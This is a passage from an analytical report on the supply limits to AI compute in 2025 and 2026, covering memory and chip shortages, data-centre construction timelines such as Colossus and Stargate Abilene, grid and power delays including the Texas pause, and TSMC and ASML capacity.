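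AI companies can usually outbid these buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the accelerators made for the four large designers in 2025 cost about $53 billion. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from computing products between February and October of that year. If memory made up 60 per cent of the component cost, doubling its price would have added about $32 billion, less than a third of that Nvidia revenue. A company that makes cheap phones at a small profit can't absorb a similar increase.

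Akimitsu argues that a higher price for an input far up the supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is such a small part of that cost. This is true of many minerals but less true of memory. According to Epoch AI, memory accounted for 63 per cent of what designers spent on accelerator components by the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent, and processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. Newer accelerators carry more memory, so the rising share doesn't prove there is a shortage. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a B300, from the Blackwell generation, has 288.

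Nvidia's recent contracts are better evidence that memory has become a severe limit. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory agreements. About $203 billion of the total is for the financial year from February 2027 to January 2028. Higher costs have also begun to affect its profits. Production cost about $25 per $100 of sales in the latest quarter, and Nvidia expects this to rise to $28 to $29 in the next because it is honouring prices already agreed with customers. It plans to charge more from 2027.

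Such contracts reduce the fear of cancelled orders that slowed chip-tool makers in earlier booms. Nvidia is taking on firm obligations, and Colette Kress, an Nvidia executive, said it could also pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. If demand collapses, Nvidia will bear much of the loss.

Even so, spending on this scale adds little output in the near future. Along with the $111 billion in new commitments, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from about 70 per cent to 75 per cent. That raises forecast revenue for the year by only 3 per cent (1.75 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 1.03), and some of the increase may come from higher prices. Nvidia's earlier forecast presumably included some of the new supply, and many of the contracts cover later years. Still, the increase is small given that Nvidia says demand exceeds what it can make.

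### How long a custom accelerator takes

Large AI companies increasingly design their own accelerators, usually with a partner such as Broadcom, which turns the design into a chip that TSMC can make. Google designed, tested and built its first TPU and installed it in data centres in 15 months, finishing in 2015. The chip was comparatively simple, as it used a 28 nm process that was several years old, needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging, and fitted into Google's existing servers.

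OpenAI's first chip took a little over two years from the start of design to the first deliveries, compared with less than a year for the quickest Bitcoin mining chips. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had been working on the chip with Broadcom for 18 months, which puts the start in about April 2024. Broadcom had started shipping it by September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

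A company that has designed chips before can release new ones more often, because one team can start the next design while another finishes the current one. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of Google's TPU v5p to the last quarter of 2023 and those of the v6e to the third quarter of 2024. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i, two generations after the v6e, in the summer of 2026.

Shipments of a new chip can keep increasing for many months after the first deliveries. Google received an estimated 15,000 v5p chips in the first quarter of shipments, 83,000 in the second and 145,000 in the third. Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and passed 400,000 a quarter only at the end of 2023. Nvidia's largest customers had their first Rubin systems running within about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation. Nvidia had ordered enormous quantities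 of components in advance, so the faster start reflects preparation more than faster manufacturing.

Custom chips face the same shortages as other AI chips because they use TSMC's wafers and packaging, and memory from the same three companies. A TPU that Google adds when supply is short may therefore mean one fewer accelerator for someone else. Custom chips can help if they get more computing out of the scarce parts. Meta and Microsoft also have custom designs, but Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

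Large buyers have to order well ahead even when a chip is in full production. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity that will become available from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion since the end of 2025, and its demand for computing can't have grown much more slowly. Because the new hardware was at least eight months away, the company was willing to rent an entire data centre from a competitor in the meantime.

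### Two forecasts from 2024

Some people expected the shortage. In 2024 the consulting firms BCG and Bain both forecast whether AI would use up the world's supply of chips, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The BCG Henderson Institute thought a structural scarcity of computing power was unlikely. Using moderate assumptions about supply and high ones about demand, it projected that generative AI would need only about 34 per cent of the AI computing capacity in the world's data centres by 2028. It expected computing to remain affordable and widely available, but warned that a lack of electricity could change this.

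BCG's forecast looks wrong so far. According to Epoch AI, advanced wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were sold out, and rental prices were still rising in early 2026. The forecast could still prove right by 2028 if new factories catch up with demand, but a shortage lasting three years suggests a structural cause.

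BCG's 34 per cent figure was also a poor test of scarcity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Including generative AI at Google, Meta and thousands of smaller users might bring the share close to 34 per cent or above it, but nobody has measured this well. Whatever the share, the remaining machines weren't idle. A buyer with a small share of total supply can take capacity from others, as with TSMC's wafers, but that leaves the others with too little.

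BCG was also too pessimistic about production. It thought the supply of AI chips was unlikely to grow quickly, because designs are hard to copy and the cost of a chip factory had risen from $7 billion in 2017 to $20 billion in 2023. Both obstacles are real, but the companies that already had the designs and the factories increased output severalfold, and demand grew even faster.

Bain (2024) warned that a rise in demand of about 20 per cent or more was likely to cause a chip shortage, and that AI could easily raise demand by more than that. It listed HBM, advanced packaging and substrates (the boards on which packaged chips sit) among the largest risks. HBM and packaging later became bottlenecks, and Nvidia's new supply agreements in 2026 also cover substrates.

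Bain's numbers were less accurate than its warning. It estimated that if data-centre demand for then-current GPUs doubled by 2026, CoWoS capacity would have to almost triple. By the end of 2025, capacity was nearly five times its level at the end of 2023, and it should reach about seven times that level by the end of 2026. Bain also expected much of the strain on advanced fabs to come from people buying new phones and PCs with AI features, which it calculated could require 25 to 35 per cent more output from the most advanced fabs by 2026. Instead, data centres took memory that phone and PC makers needed.

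The 20 per cent threshold is more useful for a single input than for the chip industry as a whole. In 2025 the four large designers' use of advanced wafers rose by at most about 13 per cent of the previous year's output, and wafers were not the main limit. Their spending on HBM roughly doubled, and HBM ran short even though its makers switched lines to it as fast as they could. CoWoS capacity grew by far more than 20 per cent a year but was still insufficient, because AI chips already used nearly all of it and no other customers were left to displace.

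## Data centres and electricity for AI since 2023

A finished accelerator needs a building, cooling, a network and a large supply of electricity before it can run. If these are ready, it can start within weeks. Builders who begin with bare land often need more than a year, and a new grid connection can take longer than constructing the building.

### Colossus in Memphis

On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company xAI had switched on 100,000 Nvidia H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). That puts the start in early May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based partly on satellite images, puts it on 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site. Counting from that date, the work took 131 days, so Musk's claim is roughly right for the construction.

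The 122-day figure is less accurate as a measure of the whole project. Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) describes the 122 days as "from conception to completion", but fabs make the dies about four months before a finished chip ships, so either xAI ordered its chips before construction began or Nvidia supplied it with chips meant for another customer.

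xAI also used an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory that had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* reports that builders had quoted Musk 18 to 24 months for a data centre. The factory had a 15-megawatt power supply, but the first 100,000 GPUs needed about 139 megawatts, not counting cooling.

According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, utilities told xAI that supplying enough power would take years, so the company brought in mobile gas generators instead. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that in May 2025 an environmental law group published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at the Memphis site.

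Electricity from these generators is expensive, but leaving chips idle costs more. The computing hardware for a gigawatt of servers costs about $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). If that hardware loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle costs about $500 million a month, or about $70 million a month for the first 139 megawatts at Colossus.

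Installing the chips was quick. Nvidia said training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Lockwood's notes on supercomputers. Training can't have used the whole cluster at first, because Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 GPUs were running on 11 August.

xAI says it doubled Colossus to about 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. That would have been early December 2024. Epoch AI gives 17 February 2025, or 168 days, because xAI then reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Both dates can be right if many of the chips were in the building before they worked together. The permanent power supply took longer still. A second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and a third looked complete only in February 2026.

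### Colossus 2 and Abilene

xAI's next site and OpenAI's largest one show how long it takes to reach a gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million American homes. Epoch AI distinguishes IT power, which the computing hardware can draw, from facility power, which includes cooling and is 20 to 50 per cent higher.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
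| First computing | August 2024 (under 4 months) | October 2025 (8 months) | September 2025 (16 months) |
| 1 GW of facility power | – | April to June 2026 (13 to 16 months) | About November 2026 (29 months) |
| Latest estimate of IT power | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |

The dates for 1 gigawatt assume that facility power is 1.4 times IT power, Epoch AI's usual ratio for companies other than the largest cloud providers. The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80 per cent of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

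At Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building. It placed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX claims in its stock-market filing, quoted in Westfield's *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), that the site came online in 91 days. But 233 days passed between the first land clearing and the first computing, so SpaceX must have started counting long after the clearing began.

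On 17 January 2026, Musk also prematurely called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images at the time suggested that it had enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power was 239 megawatts that month and reached 946 megawatts in June.

In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is putting up eight buildings for OpenAI, and Oracle owns the chips. Crusoe had a head start because a 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022 could supply the first two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024 and the arrival of the first racks to June 2025, after about a year of construction. The first building, with 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, was fully working about three months after the racks arrived.

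Sixteen months seems fairly normal, since SemiAnalysis, as cited by Bisnow, puts other large training clusters at around 15 months. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation. In November 2025, its estimates for reaching a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years after the start of construction. The shortest was xAI's plan for Colossus 2, which the company did not meet.

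Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Colossus 2 passed that level two to four months late, and Abilene about four months late. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana also passed it. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta had only 676 and 636 megawatts of IT power in late November, so their facility power was probably still below 1 gigawatt. Builders of sites this large seem to miss their dates by months rather than years.

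### Waiting for electricity

Before a utility connects a large data centre, it has to check whether its power stations and lines can supply the site when demand is highest. If they can't, someone has to build more capacity. Cleanview puts the wait at more than five years in Virginia and in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the eastern United States. Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that a new long-distance line takes about a decade and that the utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections.

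Doubtful applications make the queues longer. By August 2026 large users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 per cent of it for data centres. That is more than five times ERCOT's record demand, and experts consider much of it speculative or duplicated (Utility Dive, 2026). A developer who doesn't know which utility will be quickest has a reason to apply to several, much as chip buyers place duplicate orders in a shortage. Across the United States, the data company SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, that were supposed to open in 2026. It now expects about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, to do so.

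A site also needs transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines in steps until servers can use the power. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and American buyers commonly waited two to three years for them in 2025. A whole substation can take about as long. Abilene's second substation, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, was unfinished in January 2026, almost 20 months after land clearing began. It looked complete in July.

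Developers who want to generate their own power also have to wait for gas turbines, which had a backlog stretching into the early 2030s, according to a Neon Vagabond article from about 2025. Small mobile turbines are easier to get. The Decoder reports that SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on turbines for xAI over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones.

Local opposition can stop a project even when the equipment is available. The civil rights organisation NAACP has sued xAI over nearly 30 turbines that it ran without permits near Memphis, and the US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had violated federal law. The town of Lordstown, Ohio, has banned further data centres, and residents have opposed an OpenAI site in Michigan, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

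### The Texas pause

Texas has more of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks than any other state. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centres until ERCOT had audited their use of energy, water and public money. ERCOT had been about to study a first group of projects together, including about 300 data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Developers had submitted projects totalling about 205 gigawatts for this study, according to a lawyer at Bracewell (2026). ERCOT said it would miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for the results but couldn't give a new date.

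The pause also delayed 17 large users, mostly data centres, that had passed every technical check and needed only permission to switch on. They planned to increase their demand to 6.6 gigawatts over about five years. If they grew evenly, a four-month delay would reduce their demand by December by about 0.4 gigawatts, equal to 2 per cent of the roughly 20 gigawatts of facility power at the 99 AI sites Epoch AI covers. Companies with an existing connection could carry on, and in September Oracle said two more buildings in Abilene were ready.

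Texas's utility commission allowed ERCOT to keep processing applications during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). On 21 September, Abbott also asked for a pause on environmental permits. He lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

Later that month the state's environmental agency resumed reviewing permits because ERCOT had finished collecting data on the projects' effects on communities (Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The agency soon issued at least one permit, for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

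Grid approvals were still on hold in early December until the audit was finished. ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it to the commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office in January and could extend the pause. The longer the pause lasts, the more it will affect capacity in 2028 and later, because most projects in the delayed study are at an early stage.

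### Ways round the queue

The most common shortcut is a private gas plant. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that xAI's sites around Memphis had about 1.2 gigawatts of gas generation by early 2026. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites also use on-site gas. The Abilene site combines gas with grid power, and its ten-turbine plant looked complete in March 2026. Two larger sites, one with 2.0 gigawatts in Shackelford County, Texas, and one with 2.2 gigawatts in New Mexico, should be complete at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects on-site gas to save time but raise costs. On-site gas also requires turbines, an air permit and a gas pipeline, so only some developers can copy xAI.

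A data centre may be able to connect sooner if its owner agrees to use less power when the grid is strained. In an invented example, a region can supply 10 gigawatts, and its existing customers use more than 9 for only 40 hours a year. A 1-gigawatt data centre could connect without new power stations or lines if it shut down for those 40 hours, which are less than half a per cent of the year, but not if it always ran at full power.

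Companies can pause a training run for a few hours, but they can't easily turn away paying users. Batteries can cover part of the power shortfall. The 1.4-gigawatt Stargate site in Michigan, due at the end of 2028, will get all its power from the local utility, and the project will pay for a battery system to support it. Neither batteries nor flexible contracts shorten the wait for a transformer or a power line to the site.

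Former Bitcoin mines already have both, and AI companies can outbid the miners for the power. CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lancium all came from cryptocurrency mining. The heise online article *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* lists all three as partners in Abilene. Epoch AI gives the following figures for four converted mining sites, in H100-equivalents. Those in the last column are projections from June 2026.

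| Site | End of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 40,000 | 130,000 | 250,000 by mid-2026 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 20,000 | 110,000 | 470,000 by March 2027 |
| Marble, North Carolina | – | 79,000 | – |
| Helios, Texas | 0 | 0 | 480,000 by 2028 |

A cryptocurrency mining shed lacks the cooling, backup power and fast network that AI servers need, so converting one is closer to rebuilding it. Core Scientific's project in Denton will have 394 megawatts and cost up to $6.1 billion, according to Lockwood. Its computing capacity grew from zero in December 2024 to 40,000 H100-equivalents a year later. In spring 2026 the four sites together had about 320,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

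More efficient chips also allow data centres to do more computing with the available electricity. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, but the record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates are equivalent to growth of about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

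### Joining the chips into one cluster

Accelerators that train one model together constantly exchange data, so a slow link can leave them all idle. At Colossus, a single network connects servers with eight GPUs each. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving either server's operating system.

Cables run from the servers to switches, which pass data on to other switches. Copper works only over a few metres at these speeds, so longer links use optical fibre. Each end of a fibre needs a transceiver, a small plug-in device with lasers that converts electrical signals to light and back.

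In a common design with three layers of switches, all links carry data at the same speed. If each switch has k ports, the network can connect

k³ ÷ 4

A full network with three layers of 64-port switches can connect about 65,000 GPUs, too few for Colossus, while 128-port switches raise the limit to about 524,000. Such a network has three links for every GPU, one from the GPU to the first layer and two between the layers. If the first link is copper and the other two are optical, each GPU needs four transceivers, one for each end of each optical link. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs then needs 400,000 transceivers, and a cluster of one million needs 4 million, so the supply of transceivers has to grow about as fast as the supply of GPUs.

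The makers of lasers for transceivers were already struggling to meet demand in late 2025. A shortage would mainly delay large training clusters. A model that answers users' questions usually runs on a few servers at most, so an operator could use the chips for that, with a simpler network, until the lasers arrived. Epoch AI doesn't attribute any of the delays at Colossus 2 or Abilene to optical parts, although satellite images would be unlikely to show such a cause. Nvidia's revenue, which includes networking equipment, kept rising through October 2026, so optical parts were probably not the tightest limit that year.

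### Power or chips in 2026

Developers' behaviour suggests that electricity was scarce in 2026. They paid extra for gas plants, converted old mines and, in xAI's case, risked lawsuits to start a few months earlier. SynMax estimates that two-thirds of the US capacity due to open that year will probably be late or never open, though many of the announced projects may never have been realistic.

A rough calculation also suggests that there was little power to spare. At $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, Nvidia's data-centre sales of $107.6 billion between August and October amount to about 3.6 gigawatts of servers. A year of sales at that rate would amount to about 14 gigawatts, while SynMax expects 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to open in the United States in 2026. The comparison is inexact because some chips go abroad, replace older ones or go into buildings that opened earlier.

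If electricity had been a tighter limit than chip supply, unused accelerators would have piled up and buyers would have postponed deliveries. Instead, Nvidia sold more every quarter and signed multi-year contracts for memory, which was already short. A shortage of either chips or electricity could explain the rise in rental prices, since both limit the number of chips customers can use.

Chips, especially memory, were therefore probably the main limit on worldwide growth in computing capacity in 2026. Electricity delayed individual sites by months and influenced where companies built them. It was also close to limiting worldwide growth. If memory makers had delivered 50% more, many of the additional accelerators would probably have had to wait for power.

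## New fabs and lithography machines for AI, 2025 to 2026

Until 2026, AI companies got many of their additional chips by taking over production capacity that had made chips for phones and computers. This can add less as AI's share of the suitable capacity grows. Once that share reaches 80 per cent, switching all the rest to AI would raise AI chip output by only a quarter. From then on, output can grow only as fast as companies build fabs and fill them with machines, unless designers get more computing out of each wafer.

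By March 2026, Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. That month Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up. His claim seems exaggerated for the industry as a whole. Phone chips still brought in 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and their sales were growing, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. He is probably closer to right about the 3 nm node. Apple used most of that capacity in 2025 but is moving to 2 nm, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to take around 70 per cent of 3 nm wafers by 2027.

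### TSMC's new fabs

TSMC's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and machines, was about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. It rose to $40.9 billion in 2025, according to Longport (2026). The company first planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026. In July it raised the budget to $60 to $64 billion, according to the transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC left this budget unchanged in October.

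TSMC's sales have grown almost as fast as its investment. Its quarterly results and forecasts imply revenue of about $122 billion in 2025 and $176 billion in 2026, so it is investing about a third of its revenue in both years.

TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach the bottom of its spending range, it would have to spend 40 per cent more in the last quarter than in the third. Payments for machines are often uneven, but late deliveries may also have held back spending. In July Wendell Huang, the finance chief, foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion plans. In October he described the supply of equipment as tight, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the earnings call.

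C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that the company had nearly 20 fabs under construction and was expanding at an unprecedented pace. It plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years, including some for packaging, and another five or six abroad. Four of the new fabs will make 3 nm chips:

| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
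| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC is adding four fabs for a process it already runs in volume, which is unusual because the company normally stops expanding a node's capacity once it reaches its target. It is also converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips and expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027.

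If the additional Tainan fab opens on time, it will open 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it, compared with 37 months for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. It still suggests that an experienced company building at home can add a fab in well under the usual three years.

Daily News' *TSMC Says AI Demand Acceleration Exceeds 30-Year History Despite 5x Fab Speed* reports that Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the company was building fabs at five times its historical speed and still couldn't meet demand. The figure probably refers to how many fabs it builds at once, because no announced project takes a fifth of the usual time. By July, TSMC's forecast of the machines it needed was 1.9 times its forecast from late 2025. Toolmakers can't double their production within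 months, and Hou named this and a shortage of construction workers among the main limits.

In July, Wei said the gap between demand and supply was "so big" and that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

### Patel's estimate of machines per gigawatt

New fabs for advanced chips need ASML's EUV machines, which print the finest layers by reflecting light off a patterned mask onto the wafer. A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer.

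Patel estimated how many EUV lithography machines the industry needs to make a gigawatt of AI chips in a year. He started with Nvidia's Rubin generation, which takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM to fill a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes, so the 3 nm wafers need about 1.1 million in total. He put the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million, which implies an average of about five passes for each 5 nm or DRAM wafer.

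He assumed that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90 per cent of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, it can make

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

A gigawatt requires 2 million passes, which is 3.4 machines at 590,000 passes per machine. Patel used 3.5. By his figures, these machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre with its chips costs about $50 billion.

The world already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700 in 2030. If all 700 made only AI chips, they could produce enough for about 200 gigawatts a year, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

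That is far more than the industry makes now. Nvidia recently sold chips at a rate of about 14 gigawatts a year, and other designers' chips might bring the total to 20. By Patel's ratio, making 20 gigawatts of chips a year takes about 70 EUV machines, or roughly a quarter of all that exist. EUV machines therefore can't have been the main limit on AI chips in 2026, if AI companies could outbid other users for the machines.

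Growth could change this within a few years. If the computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt grows 1.4-fold, the electrical power they need grows about 1.8-fold a year. At that pace, it would rise from 20 gigawatts a year to 200 in about four years. Phones, ordinary processors and other memory also need EUV machines, so the limit would be reached sooner. Patel himself forecasts that ASML will become the tightest bottleneck by 2028 or 2029.

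### How fast the machines really work

The most questionable number in the estimate is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, forum user nl pointed out that ASML rates recent models at about 165 to 220 wafers an hour. Those speeds would raise the ceiling from 200 gigawatts to 400 or 500, by nl's rough estimate. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives ratings of 230 wafers an hour for the current model and 260 for one due in early 2027.

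However, the machines' speed ratings are for a certain dose of light. If a fab needs twice that dose to print its patterns reliably, each exposure takes about twice as long. Many installed machines are also older and slower. Patel said he was ignoring improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple.

Production figures suggest that the average EUV machine works well below the best ratings. Epoch AI counted about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, which is too many for 5 nm, they would have needed 76 million passes. If the three large memory makers each produced a million wafers a month with five EUV passes per wafer, a generous assumption, they would have added 180 million passes. To complete that total, 250 machines working 90 per cent of the time would have needed to average about 130 wafers an hour.

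| Wafers per hour | Passes per machine per year | Machines per gigawatt | Yearly output of 700 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 590,000 | 3.4 | 207 GW |
| 130 | 1,020,000 | 2.0 | 359 GW |
| 220 | 1,730,000 | 1.2 | 607 GW |

The 130 figure is rough because it leaves out some advanced chips, and because machines in research or in unfinished fabs lower the average even though they aren't slow. But it suggests that Patel's number is closer to actual use than the ratings are.

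The disagreement affects timing less than it seems to, because when demand grows 1.8-fold a year, machines that are twice as fast delay the limit by only about 14 months.

### Upgrades, older fabs and better designs

Chipmakers can add capacity much sooner by upgrading the machines they have than by building a fab. ASML sells packages that let installed machines process more wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading machines was about €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for these packages. Old EUV machines also stay useful, and Patel's total for 2030 includes machines that ASML shipped around 2020.

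The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether AI companies could use older fabs that make 7 nm chips without EUV. These fabs use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the finest patterns in several rounds. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the much newer B100 performs about three times as many. Part of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could copy on 7 nm, so old fabs looked like a large reserve of chipmaking capacity.

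Patel replied that operations per second understate the difference. A large model runs on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. If each chip does less, the model needs more of them and loses more time on communication. Some newer designs also won't work on 7 nm. He accepted that buyers might turn to these fabs if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power. TSMC already has some of this flexibility, because it can use some 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm capacity interchangeably.

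Patel's best example of this loss also shows how much a better design can achieve without new fabs. He said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two popular Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, at a certain response speed. Both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process, so the improvement came from design and networking rather than finer lithography. The gain applies only to particular models at a particular speed, but a limit in gigawatts is clearly not a fixed limit on useful computing. Such designs take years to develop, so a company can't obtain them at short notice.

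### ASML's plans

ASML has raised its plans since Patel made his estimate. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and intends to make about 65 in 2026. It plans to increase capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and has considered another 30 per cent in 2028. The last two columns of the table start from 275 installed machines, on the assumption that none are retired.

| Year | New EUV machines | Installed at the end of the year | Growth in installed machines |
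|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |

ASML could thus reach in 2028 the output Patel expected for 2030, but the number of EUV machines in the world would still grow by only about a quarter each year. That is also Davidson's guess for how quickly total chip production can grow when money is no obstacle. Faster machines and upgrades would increase capacity further. If ASML could double its deliveries in 2027, the number of machines would grow by 50 per cent that year instead of 25.

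In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company no longer expected planned supply to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML was looking for ways to expand by more than 30 per cent in 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). The company gave no higher target for 2027, which suggests that a year's notice is too short to add much capacity.

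Much of the difficulty lies with ASML's suppliers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego makes the light source, in which lasers hit each tiny droplet of tin three times to make it emit extreme-ultraviolet light. A plant in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask. The German company Zeiss supplies the optics, about 18 extremely precise mirrors per machine by Patel's count. For 65 machines a year, Zeiss has to make around 1,200 mirrors, which is too few for mass production, and each is very hard to make. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists at Zeiss do this work, and new employees can't learn it quickly.

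ASML then assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Patel says the machine has more than ten thousand suppliers. With enough money, all of them can build larger workshops, but one late part can delay the whole machine.

Each supplier also decides how much of the expected demand to plan for. Patel says that AI developers know how much computing they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and some companies further up the supply chain plan for only half. Even small reductions compound, so if companies at four successive levels each plan for 90 per cent of what their customer requests, the last one builds for only 66 per cent of the original demand.

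### Why producers hold back

Chipmakers risk building too much even when prices are high. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a fab costs $20 billion, takes two years to build, and earns $8 billion a year during a shortage and nothing after it. The fab has to run for two and a half years to recover its cost, so the shortage must last four and a half years from the decision to build. The fab's owner has to consider demand years ahead, even if an AI company only cares about getting chips now. Chipmakers and their suppliers also remember earlier booms, when orders collapsed just as new capacity became available.

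TSMC reduces its customers' forecasts before it plans new fabs. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three AI companies each expect to win half of a market and order chips accordingly, their orders add up to one and a half times what the market needs, even if all three are sincere.

TSMC checks the buildings, locations and racks of its customers' data centres to see whether they will be able to use its chips, so that the chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States. Wei said the results were good. He expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030 but doesn't rule out a dip along the way.

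A fall in demand for other products is one reason for caution. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) quotes Wei as saying in October that TSMC was planning prudently for 2027. Expensive components were hurting sales of consumer electronics. If phone makers buy fewer chips, TSMC can shift some capacity from phone chips to AI chips, so it needs fewer new fabs for the same AI output.

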